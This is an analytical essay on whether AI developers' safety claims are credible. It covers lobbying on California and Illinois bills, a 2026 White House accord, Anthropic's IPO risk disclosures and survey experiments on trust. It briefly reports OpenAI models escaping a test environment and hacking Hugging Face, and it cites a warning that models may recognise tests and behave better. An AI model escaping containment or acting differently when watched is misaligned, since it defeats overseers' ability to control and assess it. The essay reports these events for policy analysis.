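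Anthropic, by contrast, first asked for changes to the bill, including limits on the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. After the legislature adopted many of these changes, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, on the same day as OpenAI's letter, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. Anthropic was giving qualified support to a bill it had helped to weaken. Newsom vetoed the bill.

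OpenAI continued to argue against state rules in 2025, asking the new Trump administration for relief from them (Tech.co, *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations*). In May, Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing about competition with China and stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). His emphasis had changed a great deal since he asked for licences two years earlier, although he could oppose ill-considered rules and still want good ones.

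That August OpenAI wrote to Newsom while the legislature was considering SB 53, a narrower bill about transparency. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements once it had signed up to a comparable framework, such as the EU's code of practice for AI, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency. In a post published with the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

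Suppose Larkfield signs an agreement to let a federal agency test its models for national security risks. Under Lehane's proposal, that signature would be enough for California to count Larkfield as meeting the state's own requirements, even those the agreement never mentioned, such as reporting accidents to the state. Larkfield might also be able to leave the agreement whenever it liked. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds (2025) called the proposal an attempt to avoid the main requirements of bills like SB 53.

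OpenAI had a better case on Europe. Signing the EU's code is voluntary, but the code belongs to a binding law, and OpenAI had just announced that it would sign. Lehane was also right that some tests need security expertise that a state lacks. But he asked California to accept either a European or a federal commitment, so a voluntary federal agreement would have been enough. He doesn't mention SB 53 in his letter. The statement that OpenAI lobbied against that bill comes from a later article, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

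Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) calls it the state's second attempt to regulate the largest AI companies. SB 53 suits the test unusually well because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which the leading ones already did voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, thereby supporting an enforceable version of its own practice. Supporting the bill was fairly easy for Anthropic because it already had a framework, but that should be true of any company that already does what a law requires.

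### A liability shield, then a change of direction

*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, April 2026), citing Wired, reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444 in Illinois. The bill would shield an AI developer from lawsuits over catastrophic harm if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A developer that was merely careless could therefore escape liability.

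According to PPC Land (2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, or at a computing cost above $100 million. A developer does not have to write a safety protocol for a new model if it does not "reasonably foresee any material difference" between that model's abilities or risks and those of one it has already evaluated. The requirement therefore depends partly on the developer's own expectations, which are least reliable when a model has an ability that nobody predicted.

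The bill could help the public by giving developers a reason to publish. But publication is optional, and the reward for it, legal protection, is large. In Spence's terms, publishing a report under this bill would be a poor signal of safety, because a careless company would want that protection at least as much as a careful one. The people who gave up the right to sue would also lose a way to get internal documents that could show whether a report was true.

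In July, OpenAI's own models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, OpenAI took a very different position from its earlier one and asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It said that its own stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI was asking California to make an expensive practice compulsory, which by the test counts strongly in its favour.

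Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could also create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. But SB 53 applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so small developers would bear these costs only if the state lowered the threshold or other laws copied the requirements more widely. Kimura thought the proposal might both protect OpenAI's lead and be necessary.

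OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and wanted a stronger version a month after the hack. It may have changed its mind because it learned something from the hack, needed to repair its reputation, or had already paid for the safeguards and wanted rivals to pay too. All three explanations fit the order of events, and the record can't establish which reason mattered most.

On 28 August, OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) backed a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots. According to Reuters, OpenAI called in September for mandatory national safety rules, which addressed the complaint that it favoured federal regulation only in general terms. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter on the speed of frontier development. Endorsing a letter requires little of a company, but publicly accepting the case for going slower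 makes it harder for its lobbyists to argue that any delay would be a disaster.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI.

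The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the terms at length. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. It is to give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check them too, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. The accord resembles the 2023 commitments, with some changes:

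| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When companies check models | Before release | During training and deployment |
| What outsiders do | Carry out some of the testing | Assess whether the company's controls work |
| Who receives the results | The public, through reports on capabilities and limitations | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for a breach | None specified | None specified |
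| Prospect of a law | The White House planned an executive order and bipartisan legislation | It "may make sense to codify these steps" later |

The accord improves on the earlier pledges by covering training, since a model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Making board members responsible could also help, because they can overrule a manager who wants to ignore a bad result.

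But the signatories didn't promise to tell the public what the auditors find. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains that "morally binding", Trump's phrase, means in practice that companies face political and reputational pressure but no legal penalty. Outsiders can't put much pressure on a company over a failed audit they never hear about. The accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. So each company can decide how much time its auditor gets and whether the auditor may publish. Those same terms determined whether the evaluator's visit to Larkfield proved anything.

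Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Zuckerberg, by contrast, wrote in a post that The Western Journal reproduces that the commitments should make people more confident that each company's technology would work as intended. The accord was then a day old at most, and no auditor had assessed anything under it. If the auditors later publish what they find, people will have better grounds for confidence. Amodei was more careful than Zuckerberg, and told reporters at the White House that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

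*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) describes the accord as an attempt to avoid new government rules as public concern grew. It cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who would put stricter limits on AI. The companies may therefore have been trying to pre-empt a law. But Trump already insisted that companies should police themselves, so the accord may instead be like the schemes Lyon studied, and weak because a stronger law had no chance while he was president.

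OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to independent evaluators before the accord, so it required less change from them than from a company with no such plans. The sentence about turning the steps into law gives all six signatories a way to pass the test. A bill could copy the four steps almost word for word, add a penalty and require companies to publish the auditors' findings. A signatory that opposed the bill would have to explain its objection to enforcing a promise it had already made.

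### The charge that warnings are a strategy

Critics also make the reverse charge, that developers exaggerate the danger of AI for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar charge about companies' warnings.

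In one version of the charge, companies want rules that hurt their competitors. Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them, and that the law it had supported in California, SB 53, exempted small companies. The law's revenue threshold confirms the second point. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI had also asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers. An exemption for start-ups doesn't fully answer the charge, though, because a large developer could still gain from a rule that burdens another large developer whose safety team is smaller.

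Another version is that warnings are advertising, because customers may conclude that a model the company calls too dangerous to release widely is very capable. This could be true of particular announcements, but it doesn't easily explain why some of the starkest warnings have come from former employees, as Eastland mentions, who no longer have a product to promote. Frightening the public also increases support for laws that could restrict the company's sales.

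The test also applies to warnings. A company that calls its technology potentially catastrophic should support rules that could stop its own models from doing harm, even when the rules are expensive. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal would have given an agency that power. OpenAI moved away from that position in its letters on state regulation in 2024 and 2025, then came closer to it in its requests in August and September 2026. Anthropic's support for SB 53 was more consistent with its warnings, although a duty to publish a framework is much milder than a licensing requirement.

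A warning can also be both self-serving and true. OpenAI may have gained from talking about dangerous models, but its models did break into Hugging Face. A company that exaggerates how dangerous AI is in general might also safety-wash by exaggerating how well it controls its own models, because together the two claims suggest that customers and governments should trust it rather than anyone else.

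Letters and testimony can't establish a company's motive, partly because people within a company disagree. Tech.co reports that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging California Governor Gavin Newsom to lead on AI regulation. OpenAI's official position, however, was that he should leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government.

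## What developers tell investors and business customers

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus, which describes its business and lists what could go wrong. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a developer has more reason to be careful in one than in a letter to a governor. Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices share sales.

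The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, elects most of the board. The seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

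Ordinary shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders to either cut or raise spending on safety. After reading the filing closely for his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. If he is right, how well the structure protects safety depends mostly on what the founders want.

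### Promises and warnings

Anthropic uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in its IPO filing but tells investors it can't assure them that it will achieve that purpose, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* quotes a letter to shareholders in which the founders call the company "deeply values-driven". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also says its approach differs from a typical company's, and mentions strict guardrails and trusted access programmes to block misuse.

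The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 are less reassuring. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will restrict the right capabilities. Attackers may get around its filters and monitoring, or someone may accidentally switch them off.

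Some of the warnings are specific. Anthropic describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that manipulated its coding tool to attack roughly 30 targets in 2025 and succeeded in a few cases. It also warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors learn more from the insurance warning than from a general statement that AI is dangerous, because without that coverage shareholders might bear the loss.

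Anthropic made its boldest commercial claim about safety in an earlier draft of its IPO filing, which circulated among investors in September. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company called building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI a collective responsibility and added that "the market will reward it". In the same draft, the company said that the returns on safety spending were unclear, called safety work "resource-intensive", and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. In the October filing, it warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

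A company can honestly believe that the market will reward safety and still be unsure of it. But investors can't do much with the belief, because it doesn't include when the reward will come or how large it will be. The warning about competitors is more useful. It is unwelcome news for someone buying shares in a fast-growing company, and it shows when Anthropic would be most tempted to cut corners.

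The phrase "limited funds" needs context. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Chips and skilled researchers may be scarce at any price, but for now Anthropic's safety spending depends more on its priorities than on what it can afford.

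### The 6% figure

Wang and Soni found no figure for safety spending in the September draft. Anthropic had published a related figure that month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

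This is a share of research computing, and Anthropic also uses computing power to serve its customers. Suppose Larkfield uses 40% of its computing power for research and 60% to serve customers. If safety takes 6% of the research part, that is 2.4% of the total. If Larkfield also runs safety filters on customers' requests, and these take 3% of the customer part, they add 1.8 points that a figure based on research alone would not include.

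The figure also leaves out salaries. Some safety work, such as asking biologists which questions a model should refuse, needs people much more than chips, so 6% may understate Anthropic's effort. The figure could also overstate that effort, since the company decides what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more closely makes it more useful and arguably safer, so a developer could raise its percentage by reclassifying that work as safety. The week measured may have been unusual, especially if a large training run started or finished in it. The share of computing power used for safety work also doesn't measure whether the work made any model safer.

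News reports disagree about what Anthropic measured. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. EconoTimes describes the 12% as the share that went to AI-driven research. On that reading, AI-driven research used about twice as much computing power as safety did. The 6% is also not directly comparable with the 20% of computing power that OpenAI pledged to safety in 2023, because the two percentages are shares of different totals.

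Still, 6% is an unflattering figure for a company with Anthropic's reputation, and no law made Anthropic publish it. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like this one. Its president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". If the evaluators publish a definition of safety work and a figure for every quarter, investors will at least see whether the share falls when competition gets tougher.

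### What page counts measure

Many reporters judged the prospectus by the length of its risk section. Their counts for Anthropic's two versions and for SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI and listed in June, were as follows:

| | Pages of risk factors | Pages in the document | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September draft | about 80 | 261 (main body) | 31% |
| Anthropic, October filing | 93 | 335 | 28% |
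| SpaceX | about 38 | 277 (main body) | 14% |

Anthropic's risk section grew by 13 pages between September and October, but its share of the document fell. Neither change shows that the company became more or less candid. The page totals may also not cover the same parts of the document, since the L.A. Times gives 318 pages for the October filing and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gives 400.

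Much of the section has little to do with safety. Anthropic discusses its dependence on Taiwanese chips, its relations with cloud providers and the difficulty of keeping key staff. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. SpaceX covered rockets, satellites and AI in fewer than half as many pages as Anthropic, so it probably went into less detail on each. But a section's length doesn't show how bluntly it warns about AI, since many of the pages may cover other subjects, such as tax.

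In the September draft, Anthropic wrote that models' potential awareness of its tests places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user, so the results Anthropic relies on when it calls a model safe may be too favourable. A page count would not reflect the importance of this admission.

### Candour or legal protection

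Wang and Soni write that few companies, if any, have warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction. A sympathetic reader would see such a warning as unusually honest from a company about to ask for tens of billions of dollars.

Lawyers may list risks because a company is harder to sue over a danger it has disclosed. Careless developers want that protection too, and phrases such as "there can be no assurance" take little effort to write, so a long list of dangers is as weak a signal of safety as the reports that would earn the liability shield in Illinois.

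Mowshowitz thinks the October filing plays down the danger. He finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary problem. In his view, the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He also thinks it understates how much it is willing to pay for safety. That may seem surprising from a company accused of safety-washing, but it makes sense in a document for investors, many of whom would see that willingness as a cost.

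One way to check his reading is to compare the prospectus with what Anthropic's staff say elsewhere. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, has put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Wang and Soni. Dario Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News. The passages reporters quote from the prospectus say AI "could" pose existential risks, but not how likely this is. An investor who read only those passages would be more worried than the reader of an ordinary prospectus, but less worried than someone who had listened to Hubinger. This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead investors. Hubinger gave his own estimate, and a company whose staff disagree about the probability would have trouble putting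 one number in a legal document.

Anthropic's statements about speed show a similar gap. After the shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But in the September draft, Anthropic had told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. According to CBS News, Anthropic lists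 the same process as a risk, because models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

Amodei could mean what he said and also hope he never has to choose. If a model turns out to be unsafe just as a rival launches a better one, he will disappoint either the investors who expected steady releases or the people who believed his promise.

Anthropic has given up business for safety. In a public exchange that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model, aggressive filtering of biology questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that such steps cost Anthropic a lot, although he thinks other considerations forced it to take several of them. Amodei was replying to the critic Nathan Calvin, whose own list included $500 billion in computing deals and the end of Anthropic's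 commitment to slow down on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control.

The legal explanation accounts well for the length of the risk section and the hedging. It accounts less well for the admission about testing, which is specific and weakens Anthropic's own evidence that its models are safe. A company interested only in protecting itself could have written something vaguer.

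### What the share price reveals

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had set eight days earlier. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Including a private share sale, the company raised $107.3 billion in the largest listing on record.

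Anthropic's share price does not show that investors rewarded a safety-minded company, or that they ignored 93 pages of warnings. Investors were also reacting to quarterly revenue that had risen 47% in three months, an operating loss, huge commitments to buy computing power, restrictions on when existing holders could sell, and the mood of the market. A first-day gain also partly reflects how low the company and its banks set the initial price, and orders for Anthropic's shares had reached about six times the number available. SpaceX, with 38 pages of risks and no comparable reputation for caution, gained 19% on its first day (Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*).

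A share price is an especially poor guide to the worst risks. Mowshowitz remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor who thought extinction quite likely would therefore have no financial reason to pay less for the shares, since no one would survive to benefit from the savings. Smaller disasters affect the price only if they cost the company money, for example through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. Larkfield's share price won't change if its model helps a criminal rob strangers and nobody traces the crime to the company.

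Some professional investors think about safety in this indirect way. In *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the L.A. Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. Before the listing, PitchBook (2026) scored the company on revenue quality, capital efficiency, governance, the durability of its competitive advantage and its independence in computing. Safety had no category of its own, though an analyst could have considered it under governance or revenue. PitchBook sells data to investors, so its scorecard is evidence of what it thinks they want to know.

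An *event study* is a better way to find out how investors react to safety news. Researchers estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then look for an unusual movement when the news comes out. Suppose Larkfield's shares usually rise and fall in line with the market, but on the day it admits that its model broke into a hospital's network, they fall by 5% while the market falls by 2%. The extra fall of 3 percentage points is the "abnormal return", which researchers attribute to the news if nothing else important happened to Larkfield that day.

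This method is hard to apply to AI news. The break-in might also reveal that the model is much more capable than anyone had realised, which could push the shares up. If Larkfield delays a release for safety reasons, its share price may fall because investors expect fewer sales this year, even if they approve of the delay. Researchers would need many incidents to average out such effects. Anthropic's shares weren't publicly traded during the AI break-ins of summer 2026, so researchers can't use their price to measure how investors reacted. Alphabet's were, but Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so trouble with one model might barely move its share price.

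### What business customers pay for

Amodei has argued that making models safer also helps sell them. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that he thinks businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. In *Announcements*, on its website, Anthropic describes its aim as building "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI.

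This argument is persuasive for harms to the customer, but fraudsters also want a controllable model. To protect other people, a developer has to refuse some requests, which can annoy honest customers. A drug company may pay extra for a model that follows instructions, then complain when the biology filter blocks a legitimate question. If a salesperson calls both features "safety", the customer may take evidence that the model is reliable as evidence that it is hard to misuse.

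PitchBook estimated in June that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and that more than 1,000 customers had contracts worth over $1 million a year. This success fits Amodei's argument, but Anthropic could also have achieved it simply by making the best tool for writing code. When explaining its success to investors, Anthropic has tended to emphasize usefulness. In the September draft it said that new models drove customers' usage and therefore its revenue. In the October filing it described individuals who "experience Claude's value firsthand" and then push their employers to adopt it.

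Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth mainly on the quality of its models compared with its rivals', along with a dispute over data retention. This is one observer's account of one quarter, but if he is right, customers still cared a great deal about which model worked best, despite Anthropic's reputation for safety.

There is some independent evidence that Claude is safer in one respect. In a March 2026 report cited by The New Republic, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots. Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help users plan violent attacks, and the only one that tried to dissuade them. So Anthropic can make a true safety claim here, but the test doesn't show that any business chose Claude for that reason.

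Companies also describe their products differently to customers and to investors. The New Republic complains that Anthropic tells investors regular use of its product could have effects on mental health that "are not yet fully understood", and argues that users deserve the same warning. Few people will read a prospectus before signing up for a chatbot, so a developer that discloses a known danger only where the law requires it could still be safety-washing its customers.

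Business customers' choices may eventually provide better evidence. According to Business Today, Anthropic warned in the September draft that many of its large clients had no long-term contract, and that two customers had supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. Clients without long-term contracts could leave quickly after a serious incident. If they moved to a developer with a better safety record and a slightly weaker model, that would be good evidence that they were paying for safety.

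## Experiments on how safety claims affect voters, buyers and job seekers

Sales figures and share prices can't isolate the effect of a safety claim, because a company that makes one usually differs from its rivals in other ways. In an experiment, researchers show the claim to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. If the groups then behave very differently, the claim is probably the reason. Experiments can therefore help show whether people actually discount what a company says about itself, which economic theory leaves open.

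### Voters, activists and officials

The most direct test comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. They found that relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules.

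This supports the pre-emption model. The programmes worked even on activists and officials, who have more practice than most voters at judging corporate promises. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, which gives AI developers a reason to make their pledges together, as they did at the White House in 2023 and 2026. Those joint pledges could also be explained by a president wanting as many companies as possible at an impressive ceremony.

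Malhotra, in an article for Stanford's business school (2019), notes some evidence that consumers care about price and not much about corporate responsibility. If so, companies need another reason to restrain themselves, and heading off regulation is a plausible one. He thinks this applies beyond pollution, for example to the stock market's circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply and may discourage governments from imposing a tax.

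Malhotra and colleagues studied modest programmes, not empty ones. But people who learn about a programme from a questionnaire can respond only to its description, so a false description would probably work just as well until somebody exposed it, as campaigners and journalists try to do in real politics. Participants in an experiment also typically hear about a programme once and give an opinion a few minutes later, so the effect might fade, or reverse once a critic has replied.

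The evidence on AI is less direct. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which participants judged possible regulations whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. The experiment didn't vary what companies had promised, so it can't show whether a promise would have changed participants' preferences.

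The same seven-country survey found no significant link between trusting technology firms and supporting AI regulation, so a company's good reputation may not weaken support for regulation. However, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which draws on a US survey, suggests that high trust in AI itself may reduce support for government intervention. A safety claim that persuades people the technology is under control could therefore reduce that support even among people who dislike the company. These findings are correlational, and the results also differ on trust in government, which was linked to greater support for regulation in the US survey but not in the seven-country survey.

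Many Americans say they are suspicious of AI companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults in June about regulations AI companies had proposed. Of those adults, 43.3% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9.1% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 14.8% thought the motives were equally mixed, and 32.8% were unsure. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* reports that Americans trust the government twice as much as they trust Anthropic to judge whether an AI model is safe.

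So a large group already discounts what the companies say, at least when a pollster asks about the companies' motives. A reassuring announcement may still sway them, just as people who say they ignore advertisements may still buy the advertised brand. The third who were unsure may be easier to persuade. A pledge would also have to overcome strong support for oversight, which *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* found in a representative survey of 2,000 US adults.

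None of these AI studies varies what a developer has promised and then measures support for a law. An experiment that did so would be fairly simple. Researchers could describe a bill requiring outside tests of AI models to four randomly chosen groups, and tell them different things about the companies:

| What the group reads | What its answers would reveal |
|---|---|
| Only the bill | How much support the bill has without a pledge |
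| The bill, and a promise by leading developers to allow outside tests | Whether an unverified promise reduces support |
| The bill, the promise, and confirmation by an auditor who is free to publish | Whether proof reduces support more than the promise alone |
| The bill, the promise, and news that the developers broke an earlier one | Whether people take a company's record into account |

Suppose 60% of people support the bill when they read nothing else. If support falls to 52% both after a bare promise and after one confirmed by an auditor, voters are giving the two equal weight. If support falls only after the confirmed promise, they are sensibly discounting the unconfirmed one. The researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 55%. They could then show half the participants a critic's reply and question everyone again two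 weeks later. They could also offer to send messages from participants to their representatives, since writing a message takes more effort than ticking a box.

### Buyers, audits and labels

In February 2024, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho asked 600 people in Singapore to grade imaginary AI companies (*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, 2025). Each description combined five features, such as the standards the company followed and how much it explained about its technology. Each feature had three levels, which made 243 possible companies. Each participant graded 40, and the researchers discarded the first 13 grades as practice.

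A company with the worst level of every feature received a grade of about 2.9. Some of the improvements raised the grade much more than others:

| Feature of the company | Compared with | Rise in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fully explains how its technology works | Explains nothing | 1.82 |
| Explains selectively | Explains nothing | 0.87 |
| Considers the benefits to society and uses customers' feedback | Does neither | 1.52 |
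| Follows international industry standards | Follows its own standards | 0.62 |
| Follows national industry standards | Follows its own standards | 0.47 |
| Makes technology that copes with many complex environments | Copes only with standard ones | 0.14 |

People preferred outside standards to a company's own, which is encouraging. But a full explanation raised the grade about three times as much as international standards did, and nothing in the description indicated that an ordinary person could understand the explanation or that an expert had checked it. Prissé and colleagues conclude that simply explaining the technology in public seems to give people confidence. If they are right, a developer can gain trust by publishing a long technical document that few customers will read.

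A company that was both open and responsive to customers gained more than the sum of the two separate effects. Prissé and colleagues interpret this as people trusting a company's words when its actions support them. However, participants saw only short statements presented as facts, so the experiment can't show whether they would distinguish a company that explains itself from one that merely claims to. The researchers also didn't describe how often the technology caused harm, so the low score for coping with complex environments doesn't mean that people are indifferent to safety. Participants received the same voucher whatever grades they gave, so they lost nothing by trusting the wrong company.

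In a survey experiment on AI audits, 3,002 participants gave firms credit for carrying out audits but valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. People therefore seem to value external audits more when they know who did the audit. A developer that announces it has "completed a rigorous safety audit" does not say who did it.

Certification labels are meant to spare people from reading an audit. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), an article in the journal Psychology & Marketing, notes that many users can neither judge an AI system nor understand an auditor's findings, and reports that labels increase adoption by increasing trust. Research on such labels has also found that they work better when they list the principles behind them, and that they help in both high-stakes and low-stakes uses.

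Seeing a labelled system also made people trust unlabelled ones less. This supports the idea that a company that says nothing about safety will look bad if its rivals call their products safe. The effect could also harm a careful small developer that can't afford certification, if customers leave it for a careless company that can.

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, argue that a label can be a useful cue if it reflects a genuine and credible audit. But labels work because people don't have to check what is behind them, so a label with no real audit behind it might work too. Amtivo's *Britain's trust problem*, a survey about trust marks in general, provides limited evidence of this. When Amtivo asked British adults about a mark it had invented, 37.4% of men and 26.7% of women claimed to be familiar with it. The people most confident that they could spot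 a fake were more than three times as likely to claim this. Amtivo sells certification, so it benefits if people worry about fake marks, and people who claim to recognise a logo may not rely on it. But a developer could exploit the same confusion by designing a badge that looks official.

An experiment with real spending would show whether a safety badge invented by a developer misleads buyers. Researchers could give each participant £20 and a task that requires an AI assistant, then let them choose between a cheaper assistant with no badge and a more expensive one with a badge. Some participants would see a badge invented by the assistant's maker, and others would see one from a named auditor, with a link to the report. The researchers would record how much extra people paid for each badge and how many opened the report. If people paid £3 extra for either badge, an unscrupulous developer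 could invent one and charge the same extra £3 without paying for an audit.

### Job seekers

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested whether people will work for less if an employer seems socially responsible. Stated opinions are a poor guide because it is easy to tell a researcher that you would accept lower pay for a good cause. Burbano therefore ran two field experiments in which people sought paid work online and didn't know they were in a study.

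In one experiment, Burbano posed as a company hiring through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The final sample was 434 American workers. A control group of 92 read nothing about the company's charitable giving. The others read one of four messages about it. Some read that the company had given 1% of its profit to charity the year before, and others that it would donate 10 cents when they finished.

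Each worker then indicated which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept for a one-minute job interpreting an image. Burbano drew a payment at random and gave the job only to workers who had agreed to that amount. It was in workers' interest to answer honestly, because overstating their minimum couldn't raise the pay and could lose them a job they would have been happy to do.

Workers in the control group wanted 15.8 cents on average, and those who had read about the charity wanted 14.0, or 11% less. This difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Nearly all of it came from workers with a perfect approval rating from previous employers. In the control group, they wanted about 7 cents more than other workers, but among those who had read about the charity, the gap was less than 1 cent. However, only about 25 people in the control group had a perfect rating.

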